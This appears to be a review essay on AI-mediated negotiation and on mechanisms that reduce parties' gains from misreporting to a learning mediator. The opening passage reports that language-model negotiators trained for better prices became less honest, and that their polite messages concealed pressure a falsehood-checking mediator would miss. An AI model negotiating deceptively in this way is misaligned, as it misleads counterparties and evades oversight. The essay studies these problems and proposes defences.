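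A buyer trained against an untrained seller learned to lower the price by about 45% of the surplus. With a surplus of 60, as in the sale of the machine, that is a price cut of 27. Training only the seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. Under one method, the average price was higher than the most the buyer should have paid, so the untrained buyer made a loss.

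The trained agents also became less honest. The buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35 points and the seller's by up to 0.72. Since nothing rewarded dishonesty directly, this suggests that training a company's negotiator to get good prices could be enough to make it deceptive.

The researchers also trained a single model in both roles, so that it bargained against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour, more negotiations failed, and the combined gain fell by up to 14% of the available surplus. This resembles the earlier case where the buyer and seller both exaggerated until there was no deal. In an example from this training, the messages remained polite and bland while the offers went beyond what the other side could accept. A mediator that only checked messages for false statements would miss this pressure.

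These results rely on one language model's grades of the others' honesty, and the training used only one small base model. The agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they could not feign rejection in one deal to gain in a later one. The experiments also had no mediator. An agent trained to bargain with a mediator might learn different lies from one trained against another bargainer, and might gain more from them.

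### Priorities that change during a dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested an AI mediator with human participants. In their scenario, a buyer believes that an online shop sent the wrong basketball jersey, and the seller says the buyer misread the listing. They argue over a refund, the negative reviews they have posted about each other, and apologies. In all 164 disputes, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, untrained people recruited online mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator.

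Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four issues to show how much each mattered to them. The mediator could see these points and use them to suggest trade-offs. The AI mediator did so after 38% of the parties' messages, and the human mediators after 7%. Disputes ended without agreement 47% of the time with the AI, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

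Sellers stated their priorities again after a single conversation about a disputed jersey, and their answers had changed a lot. The average rank correlation between the two sets was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For comparison, a seller who ranked four issues and then swapped the top two and the bottom two would have a correlation of 0.6.

Sellers may have changed their rankings without having lied the first time, as with the ratings that shifted in Bergen and Kraus's study. Some may have discovered what mattered to them only when the buyer refused to concede it. Others may have given rough answers both times, since nobody in the experiment owned the shop. The correlation is an average over the sellers, so it does not show whether the AI mediator caused more change than a human mediator or no mediator would have.

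The payment scheme might also have affected the answers. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for reaching goals they had marked as important. This bonus was meant to make them stick to their stated priorities, but it also rewarded them for marking easy goals as important. A seller who expected to lose the argument over the refund could have assigned few points to it and most to the buyer's review, which turned out to be worth only 14 points to the buyer. Hale and Gratch did not test whether anyone did this. Because the sellers chose their own priorities, there were no true values to compare their statements with.

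### What a mediator gains from true values

Erdogan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assigning the values themselves. In one part of their study, two AI agents held different amounts of two resources and could trade them. They either negotiated directly for up to eight messages or received a proposal from a mediator. The mediator ran on the same language model as the agents and had instructions to maximise their total gain. A mediated trade took place only if both agents privately accepted it.

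The researchers ran both versions in 30 markets with four language models and varied how much information was available. At the lowest level, the agents knew only their own values. At the middle level, they also knew which resource the other agent preferred, and at the highest level they knew each other's exact values. The mediator received the information that each level allowed.

When the mediator knew the agents' exact values, it came close to the largest possible total gain. When it had little information or only rankings, it did worse than direct negotiation, because the agents could learn about each other by talking, while the mediator had only the information it was given. In direct talks, the agents did better when they knew only each other's rankings than when they knew exact values, which some of them used to demand more. A mediator that keeps exact values private can therefore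 use them without helping either side demand more.

The total gain doesn't measure how the agents divide it, as one of the markets shows. In this market, the agents trade two resources, here called iron and coal. Agent A has three units of iron and one of coal, and values iron at 5 per unit and coal at 95. Agent B has one unit of iron and three of coal, and values iron at 55 and coal at 45. If A trades all its iron for three units of coal, A gains 270 and B gains 30, for a total of 300, the most they can achieve. If B instead gives only one unit of coal for the three units of iron, B gains 120 and A gains 80, so the total falls to 200.

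B would prefer the smaller total. If the mediator maximised reported gains, B could get that outcome by claiming that coal was worth 96 per unit to it. Coal would then appear slightly more valuable to B than to A, so the mediator would move only the one unit needed for A to accept. B's true gain would rise from 30 to 120, and A's would fall from 270 to 80.

The agents in the experiment could not misreport their values, since the researchers gave the mediator the true ones. The near-perfect result is therefore an upper limit on what mediation could achieve if parties reported honestly. The mediator also didn't interview anyone before making its proposals, so its poor results with little information may understate what a system that asks questions could do. Asking questions would give the mediator the information it lacked, but would also let B claim that its coal was worth 96.

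### Misreporting where honesty is best

Rules that make honesty optimal would remove B's reason to lie, but people do not always recognise that honesty is their best choice under such rules. A well-studied example is the second-price auction, in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is always best. Suppose an item is worth 80 to a bidder, and she bids 90. Bidding 90 instead of 80 changes the result only if the best competing bid is between 80 and 90, and then she wins but pays more than the item is worth to her.

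In laboratory experiments published in 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found that people in second-price auctions persistently bid too much. Bidders did much better when the price rose step by step and each person decided when to drop out. The best strategy is essentially the same in both formats, but it is easier to see in the second because a bidder only has to decide at each step whether she would still pay that price.

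People make similar mistakes when they rank options. In 2006, Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez tested rules for assigning pupils to schools, including some under which it is always best to rank schools in your true order of preference. Many participants still misreported under those rules, often by moving a school where they had a secure place up their list. They seem to have feared that they would lose the safe school if they asked for a more popular one, although this could not happen under these rules.

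The mediator's acceptance model learns from the answers people actually give, which may differ from the answers that a proof of incentive compatibility shows to be best. A person who believes that every mediator splits the difference may exaggerate to one that doesn't, and may lose a deal that would have benefited them. A posted price with a yes-or-no answer is simpler than a sealed bid, but the ultimatum experiments suggest that some people will refuse an offer they would otherwise accept if they think the refusal will affect what an AI learns.

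### No direct test yet

No published experiment appears to have let people or AI agents profit by misreporting to an AI mediator that learned from their answers. The table compares how close the main studies come to this setup.

| Study | A third party proposes deals | The system learns from participants | A false answer could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treiman and colleagues, 2023 | No | Some participants believed so | Yes, in the later session |
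| Cen and colleagues | No | Participants believed so | Yes, but not at another listener's expense |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | No | No, but agents read each other's messages | Yes |
| Hale and Gratch | It suggests trade-offs | It reads stated priorities | Possibly |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Yes | No, it receives the true values | No |

Research on mediation software has often left out strategic misreporting. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, a 2025 paper on using AI to find proposals that groups can agree on, leaves strategic agents to future work. Participants in Treiman and colleagues' study changed their answers for an AI, and Erdogan and colleagues used a mediator whose proposals could be checked against true values, but nobody seems to have combined the two in one experiment. Estimates of how much a buyer or seller could gain by misleading a learning mediator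 therefore still come from theory and simulation.

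## Training the mediator so that lying pays less

A party gains from lying to a mediator only if the lie changes what the mediator proposes. An operator can therefore reduce that gain by changing how the mediator learns from what parties say and do, even without knowing how many of them would lie.

### Learning only from other people's disputes

The most direct method is to choose the proposals a party receives without using anything that party has said or done. Suppose the mediator concludes from 500 earlier sales of used machines that 52 is a good price, and offers it to the next buyer and seller as a posted price. The buyer's answer may change the price for later pairs but not her own, so she gains nothing by falsely refusing. Amin and colleagues point out that earlier research on learning prices could ignore strategic buyers because it assumed a new buyer in every round.

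The mediator can still adjust the price to facts that neither party controls, such as the machine's age or the local price of scrap. But it can't follow a refusal of 52 with a lower price, because buyers who could afford 52 would then refuse it too. Interviews also become much less useful. A party's answers affect only strangers, so she has no reason to lie, but also no reason to think hard about them. Her decision on the price is more informative because she has something to lose.

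Ma and colleagues calculate how much surplus a platform loses while it learns from new traders, compared with using the best single price from the start. If the platform must at least break even on every trade and thresholds can change unpredictably, this loss can grow in proportion to the number of trades, so the average loss per trade never disappears.

The platform can do much better if it only has to break even over the whole series. It can then sometimes pay the seller 55 and charge the buyer 45. This produces every deal that any single price between 45 and 55 would have produced, so the platform doesn't have to find the best price exactly. It covers the difference of 10 with money from earlier deals in which it charged buyers more than it paid sellers. The total loss over *T* trades then grows roughly as *T*^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average loss per trade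 is 0.1 over 10,000 trades and 0.03 over a million, where 1 is the highest possible threshold.

Ma and colleagues let the platform earn interest on its early profits as well. With enough interest, the loss grows only as *T*^(5/7), or about 0.02 per trade over a million trades. Earlier work had reached this rate only with outside money. Growing invested profits about 2.7-fold over the whole series is enough if thresholds follow the same distribution throughout, but the paper's formula requires roughly sevenfold growth over a million trades if thresholds can change unpredictably.

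These faster methods have drawbacks for a mediator. Charging buyers more than sellers receive blocks some worthwhile deals, and a seller could stage a sale to a friend to collect the subsidy.

Organisations that return can also get around the basic safeguard. The firm that buys a machine every month has its past refusals among the records used to set its next price. The operator can exclude the firm's own records, but the firm might use several accounts or cooperate with others. Suppose the mediator proposes the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' average stated thresholds. It has records from 100 buyers, 40 of whom belong to a trade association whose members all understate their thresholds by 30. When it sets a price for one member, it ignores that member's record but still uses the other 39, so its estimate of the average buyer's threshold is about 12 too low and the member pays about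 6 less. If the mediator learned only from decisions, each member would have to turn down good deals to benefit the others, which is harder for an association to enforce.

### Making refusals expensive to fake

A mediator that has to learn from a party that keeps returning can make a false refusal cost the party more than it brings. In the earlier example, the firm with a limit of 80 refused a price of 40 once and then paid 25 for eleven months, which earned it 605 instead of 425. Suppose the mediator lowers the price only after the firm has refused 40 five times. The firm then has only seven months at 25 and earns 385, which is less than the 425 it would earn by accepting 40 at once.

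Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, built a pricing algorithm on this idea. An earlier algorithm by Amin and colleagues starts at the highest possible price, lowers it slightly after each refusal, and keeps the first price the buyer accepts. A buyer who wants a much lower price must refuse many times, but the price also falls slowly when the buyer is honest. Mohri and Muñoz Medina proved that for any algorithm of this type, there is some honest buyer against whom its losses grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

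They started instead from a fast search designed for honest buyers. On a scale of 0 to 100, it first raises the price in steps of 50. A buyer with a threshold of 80 accepts 50 and refuses 100, so the search continues between those prices in steps of 25. She accepts 75, and the next steps are 6.25 and then about 0.4. After four phases, each ending in a refusal, the seller knows her threshold to within about 0.4. The steps shrink this quickly because the seller loses a whole sale when the buyer refuses, but only a little revenue when she accepts a price slightly below her threshold.

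A strategic buyer could easily mislead this search, so the modified algorithm keeps offering a refused price until she has refused it *r* times. Mohri and Muñoz Medina proved that its strategic regret, the loss compared with knowing her threshold from the start, is at most:

(*vr* + 1)(⌈log₂ log₂ *T*⌉ + 1) + (1 + γ)γ^*r* *T* / (2(1 − γ)(1 − γ^*r*))

Here *v* is her threshold on a scale of 0 to 1, *T* is the number of rounds, and γ is how much she values each round relative to the one before. The first part is mainly the loss from refusals and grows with *r*. The second part is the loss from false refusals that are still worth making, and it shrinks quickly as *r* rises.

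For example, if *v* is 0.8, *T* is 10,000 and γ is 0.9, the bound is lowest when *r* is 74. It is then about 340, or 4% of the 8,000 that the seller could earn if it knew her threshold. Amin and colleagues' guarantee for their algorithm is about 3,200 in the same case, though it doesn't require the seller to know γ. In Mohri and Muñoz Medina's simulations, their algorithm also had far lower regret than Amin and colleagues' when neither algorithm was given γ.

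The penalty works only on impatient buyers. If γ is 0.999, the bound exceeds 8,000 for every choice of *r*, so it guarantees nothing. If the firm values each month at 0.9 of the one before, five refusals are enough to deter it, however long the series lasts. But if it values all months equally and expects to buy for ten years, the mediator would have to keep refusing for 44 months. Amin and colleagues' lower bound implies that no algorithm can entirely avoid this dependence on impatience.

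The deterrent also hurts honest parties. A firm whose limit really is 30 has to refuse 40 five times before it can buy at 25. The four extra months cost the firm 20 and the sellers it would have bought from another 20. The algorithm protects only a seller who sets his own price. A mediator would have to deter false refusals on both sides, and each time it repeated a price to one side, the other would have to wait too.

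*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) improved on the earlier guarantee with an algorithm that never lowers its price. Refusing an offer can keep the price from rising but can't bring it down, so the buyer has less to gain by refusing. Under mild conditions on how the buyer discounts future rounds, the seller's regret grows only as log log *T*, the slowest rate possible even against an honest buyer. Squaring the number of rounds adds only 1 to log₂ log₂ *T*. The algorithm also doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance, which a mediator rarely knows.

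Drutsa reached this design after finding that two price cuts are enough to let a strategic buyer cause losses in proportion to the number of rounds, if the seller's algorithm doesn't know how many rounds there will be and never goes back on a cut. An earlier algorithm with the same log log *T* rate cuts its price after a refusal but later returns to higher prices, which Drutsa thinks may confuse buyers. But a price that never falls has to start very low. In mediation, any price below 20 would fail because the seller would refuse it, and the sellers in the first rounds would get little more than their fall-backs.

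### Limiting what one person can change

The acceptance model may also learn from many people's comparisons between drafts, much as chatbots learn from comparisons between answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the people making the comparisons, called labellers, each want to steer the result.

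In one of their examples, adapted here to a contract, draft A gives the buyer and the seller 50 each, and draft B gives the buyer 75 and the seller nothing. A system that maximises the total chooses A if both answer honestly. But the buyer can answer the comparisons as though she disliked the terms that benefit the seller as much as she likes her own. A then appears worth nothing to her, so its total falls to 50, while B's stays at 75. The system chooses B, and she gains 25 while the seller loses 50.

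A single labeller can do much more damage by exaggerating how much she cares about something that matters to nobody. Suppose no one minds which city's courts would hear a dispute, but the drafts that name one city happen to suit one labeller and hurt everyone else. If she claims to care strongly about the city, the others' honest answers contain nothing to offset her claim. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one such labeller can make the result of a recent method almost arbitrarily bad, however many comparisons the others provide.

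They also proved that if no labeller can ever gain by lying, the method may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, where *k* is the number of labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which the only such rules follow one person's preference or choose between two fixed options. Suppose ten people compare two drafts and the rule follows the first person's preference. She slightly prefers A, which is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, while B is worth almost 1 to her and 1 to everyone else. The rule picks A, with an average benefit of 0.1, when B would have given nearly 1.

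They therefore propose a method that allows small gains from lying. It estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature of the output, then takes the median weight for each feature separately. Suppose five labellers' weights on early delivery are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average and the median are both 4. If the last labeller claims a weight of 60, the average rises to 14.8, but the median stays at 4. She could move the median only by claiming a weight below 4, which would lower it further from her true weight of 6.

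The estimates are never exact, and their errors can shift the median and create new reasons to lie. The method therefore chooses the policy with the best worst case across all sets of weights consistent with the data. A labeller's gain from lying is then at most proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes. Making four times as many comparisons halves this limit. The limit is also lower if each person's comparisons cover the full range of possible outcomes, including bad ones that only a lie would bring about.

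The guarantee assumes that the system can choose the level of each feature independently. That assumption often fails in contracts, where earlier delivery may be possible only at a higher price. The method also needs many participants, because one part of its possible loss of benefit shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*k*) as the number of people, *k*, grows. Another part grows with *k* unless each person makes more comparisons. With a buyer and a seller, the usual median is the midpoint of their two weights, and either can move it by exaggerating. The method can therefore protect a general model trained on many users' feedback, but not the proposals in a single dispute. Giving extra weight to records from an under-represented side would weaken the protection.

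### Rationing strong claims

A party can exaggerate its priorities freely if it can call every issue important. In 2007, the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed how to discourage this by linking decisions, so that a party that makes a strong claim on one issue can make fewer on the others.

Suppose a buyer and a seller must choose between the buyer's version and the seller's for each clause of a contract. Getting their own version is worth 3 to a person if the clause matters a lot to them and 1 if it matters little, and the two values are equally likely for each person and clause. The best rule would favour whoever cares more and toss a coin for ties, for an average benefit of 2.5 per clause. But if the mediator handles each clause separately, both people always say that it matters a lot, so every clause is decided by a coin toss and the average falls to 2.

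Suppose the mediator takes two clauses together and requires each party to mark exactly one as important. If the delivery date matters a lot to the buyer and the warranty matters little, truthfully marking the date earns her 1 more on average than marking the warranty, whatever the seller does. If both clauses matter equally to her, she has to misdescribe one, but she has no reason to prefer either choice. Under this rule, the average benefit rises to 2.25 per clause, which recovers half of the benefit lost to exaggeration.

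The result improves with more clauses because each party's true priorities come closer to the quota. With 100 clauses and a quota of 50 strong claims, a party has to misdescribe only about 4 in 100 on average, compared with one in four when there are two clauses. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of independent decisions grows, linking them can bring the outcome close to what full honesty would produce, without any payments. Their approach also covers repeated trade, where each party must report high and low thresholds about as often as the mediator expects.

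The mediator needs to know how often strong preferences really occur, because a party that may claim strong preferences on only 50 of 100 clauses, when 80 matter a lot to it, must understate 30 of them. Linking also does little about the firm whose threshold is 80 every month, because the mediator faces the same unknown number at each purchase rather than a series of independent ones.

Lang and Fink, in *A Quota-Based Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocol for Complex Contracts*, instead limit refusals by requiring each agent to accept a minimum share of the drafts in each phase. They start from the same problem as Klein and colleagues, whose hill-climbing agents kept the negotiation from reaching better contracts. The agents accept about 40% of drafts at the start and about 1% at the end. An agent does itself the least harm by taking small losses early to meet its quota, because it still has time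 to make up for them.

In 1,000 simulated negotiations, five agents considered 50,000 drafts of a contract with 50 clauses. The table shows the agents' combined benefit as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Rule for adopting a draft | Without quotas | With quotas |
|---|---|---|
| All agents must accept | 23.6 | 89.3 |
| All must accept, and agents suggest the changes | 23.4 | 92.0 |
| A majority must accept | 85.3 | 56.3 |

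Without quotas, the five agents usually got stuck within a few hundred drafts. A simple majority rule also solved most of the problem, but combining it with quotas made the results much worse, probably because the group then adopted too many harmful drafts. Participation remains voluntary in the scenario, because an agent can still leave with nothing if the final contract would make it worse off.

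These figures depend on an assumption about behaviour, because Lang and Fink programmed the agents to cooperate under quotas and to be greedy without them. They didn't test whether an agent could profit by meeting its quota dishonestly. When all five must agree, an agent could accept drafts it expects someone else to reject and save its refusals for the drafts that matter. This may be easier with only two parties, since each would have to guess what just one other party will do.

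### Adding noise

An operator can also add random error to limit the effect of each report. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced a precise version of this, called differential privacy, in 2006 to protect people whose data contribute to published statistics. A procedure is differentially private at level ε if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. In 2007, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar pointed out that this also limits what anyone can gain by lying.

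A party's expected surplus is the sum of her surplus from each possible result, multiplied by its probability. If a lie can raise each probability by at most a factor of e^ε, and her surplus is never negative because she can refuse bad deals, then the lie can raise her expected surplus by at most the same factor. When ε is 0.1, that is an increase of about 10.5%, so a buyer who would expect a surplus of 30 by being honest could gain at most 3.2 by lying.

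Suppose the mediator bases its prices on the average threshold of 1,000 buyers, on a scale of 0 to 100. One buyer can change that average by at most 0.1. A standard way to achieve differential privacy is to add a random error whose average size is this maximum change divided by ε. If ε is 0.1, the average size of the error is 1, and the prices remain useful. With ten buyers, one person could change the average by 10, so the average size of the error would have to be 100, as large as the scale itself.

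This rules out the method for a single dispute. If the price is the midpoint between two stated thresholds, either party could move it by up to 50, and the error would have to average 500. Noise is better suited to a large shared model, where leaving out each user's own data would otherwise require a separate version for each user.

The same calculation can deter false refusals. Suppose the firm expects a surplus of 385 from later purchases if it accepts the first price of 40. If an ε of 0.05 limits the effect of that decision on all later prices, refusing can add at most about 20 to the 385. Refusing would cost the firm 40 immediately, so it accepts. But the mediator then learns very little about the firm from its answer.

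The limit is weaker for anyone who supplies many records. If ε is 0.1 for each record, the combined limit for a firm with twelve records is e^1.2, which would allow it to more than triple its expected surplus by lying. The operator could treat the twelve records as one, but would then need twelve times as much noise for the same protection. The guarantee also limits the loss from a false statement, to about 9.5% of expected surplus when ε is 0.1, so a party has little to lose by lying out of habit or spite.

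### Committing to how the data will be used

All these measures work only if parties believe that the operator will apply them. A buyer who suspects that the mediator will use her answers to set her next price has a reason to distort them, even if the mediator won't use them that way. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, modelled this problem for online platforms and found that strategic behaviour by users can also make the data unreliable for later use.

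In one model, a platform announces its algorithm, and a user who understands it decides how to behave. Suppose a film service recognises only three kinds of viewer: those who like horror, those who like comedy and those who like both. One viewer enjoys many horror films and a few comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service concludes that she likes both and recommends equal amounts of each, including many comedies she dislikes. If she ignores the comedies she enjoys, it recommends horror 99% of the time. She is then better off, and the service also benefits because she clicks more often.

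The service then considers a new algorithm that recommends fewer films labelled toxic, a label that many of her favourite horror films carry. She has never clicked on a comedy, so the service predicts that she will click less. In fact she would start clicking on the comedies she likes, and her total clicks could rise, so the service might reject a change that would have helped it. Cen and colleagues proved that such errors can be nearly as large as possible even when the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform can model nearly any pattern of behaviour. If users instead respond to each recommendation on its merits, a sufficiently detailed model can make the error as small as the platform likes.

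A mediator's operator could not rely on its old records when switching to a rule that encourages more honesty. Under the midpoint rule, a buyer with a limit of 80 claimed that she could pay only 60. Her record suggests that she would refuse a posted price of 65, but she would accept it because a posted price gives her no reason to hold out. An operator that used the old records to set the new price would set it too low and lose deals with sellers who need more, so it would have to collect new data after announcing the change.

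A more detailed model of users doesn't necessarily help. Cen and colleagues show that when a platform adds a new type of user to its model, people who relied on being misclassified may have to behave even less naturally to get what they want, which can leave the platform worse off. Switching to less obvious signals has a similar weakness. If people become selective about clicking "like" and a social network responds by measuring how long they look at each post, they may start to control their scrolling too.

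Cen and colleagues instead recommend making strategic behaviour unnecessary. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if users gain nothing in the long run by behaving strategically and a user who behaves naturally receives a benefit of at least κ. The first condition resembles incentive compatibility and the second resembles voluntary participation. The second is needed because a service that recommended only videos everyone hates, or a mediator that never proposed a deal, would meet the first by giving nobody a reason to misreport.

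One proposal is to let users choose among several algorithms and explain their behaviour. A firm that sometimes needs a machine urgently could then say so, instead of worrying that the mediator will treat one expensive purchase as evidence of a higher limit. Such measures work best when the user and the platform want similar things. In a price negotiation, the firm could claim that every purchase above its preferred price was urgent. One side's choice of algorithm would also affect the other side, so both would have to agree to it.

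Cen and colleagues also doubt that waiting longer before using new data would stop strategic behaviour. They assume that when people consider how a platform uses their data, they give little weight to when the consequences arrive. That assumption challenges the penalty for refusals, which works only if the buyer cares about the months she loses. A buyer who cared only about the final price would refuse 40 no matter how many times she had to.

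A public commitment should therefore specify which data affect whose proposals, and someone other than the operator should be able to check it. The operator gives up the freedom to retrain the mediator on old conversations for new purposes. Publishing the rule also helps people who want to exploit it, as the music-player experiment suggests, so openness reduces lying only when the rule doesn't reward lying.

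The table sets out what each measure addresses, what it costs and who could still gain by lying.

| Measure | Misreport it addresses | Main cost | Who can still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only from other people's disputes | Any report meant to improve one's own terms | No tailoring to the parties' own answers | Groups whose members lie for each other |
| Repeating refused prices | Feigned rejection by returning parties | Delayed deals for honest parties and their partners | Patient organisations |
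| Taking the median of many people's weights | Exaggerated preferences in shared training data | Some lost benefit, and many comparisons per person | Either party in a dispute between two |
| Linking decisions | Overstated priorities | Parties with unusual priorities must misstate them | Parties whose decisions are too few or too similar |
| Acceptance quotas | Refusal of every draft worse than the last | Thousands of drafts and temporary concessions | Parties that can predict others' refusals |
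| Adding noise | Any report that works through shared data | Less accurate proposals | Organisations with many records |
| Committing publicly to how data are used | Signals shaped by suspicion about later use | Less freedom to reuse data and retrain | Anyone, if the published rule rewards lying |
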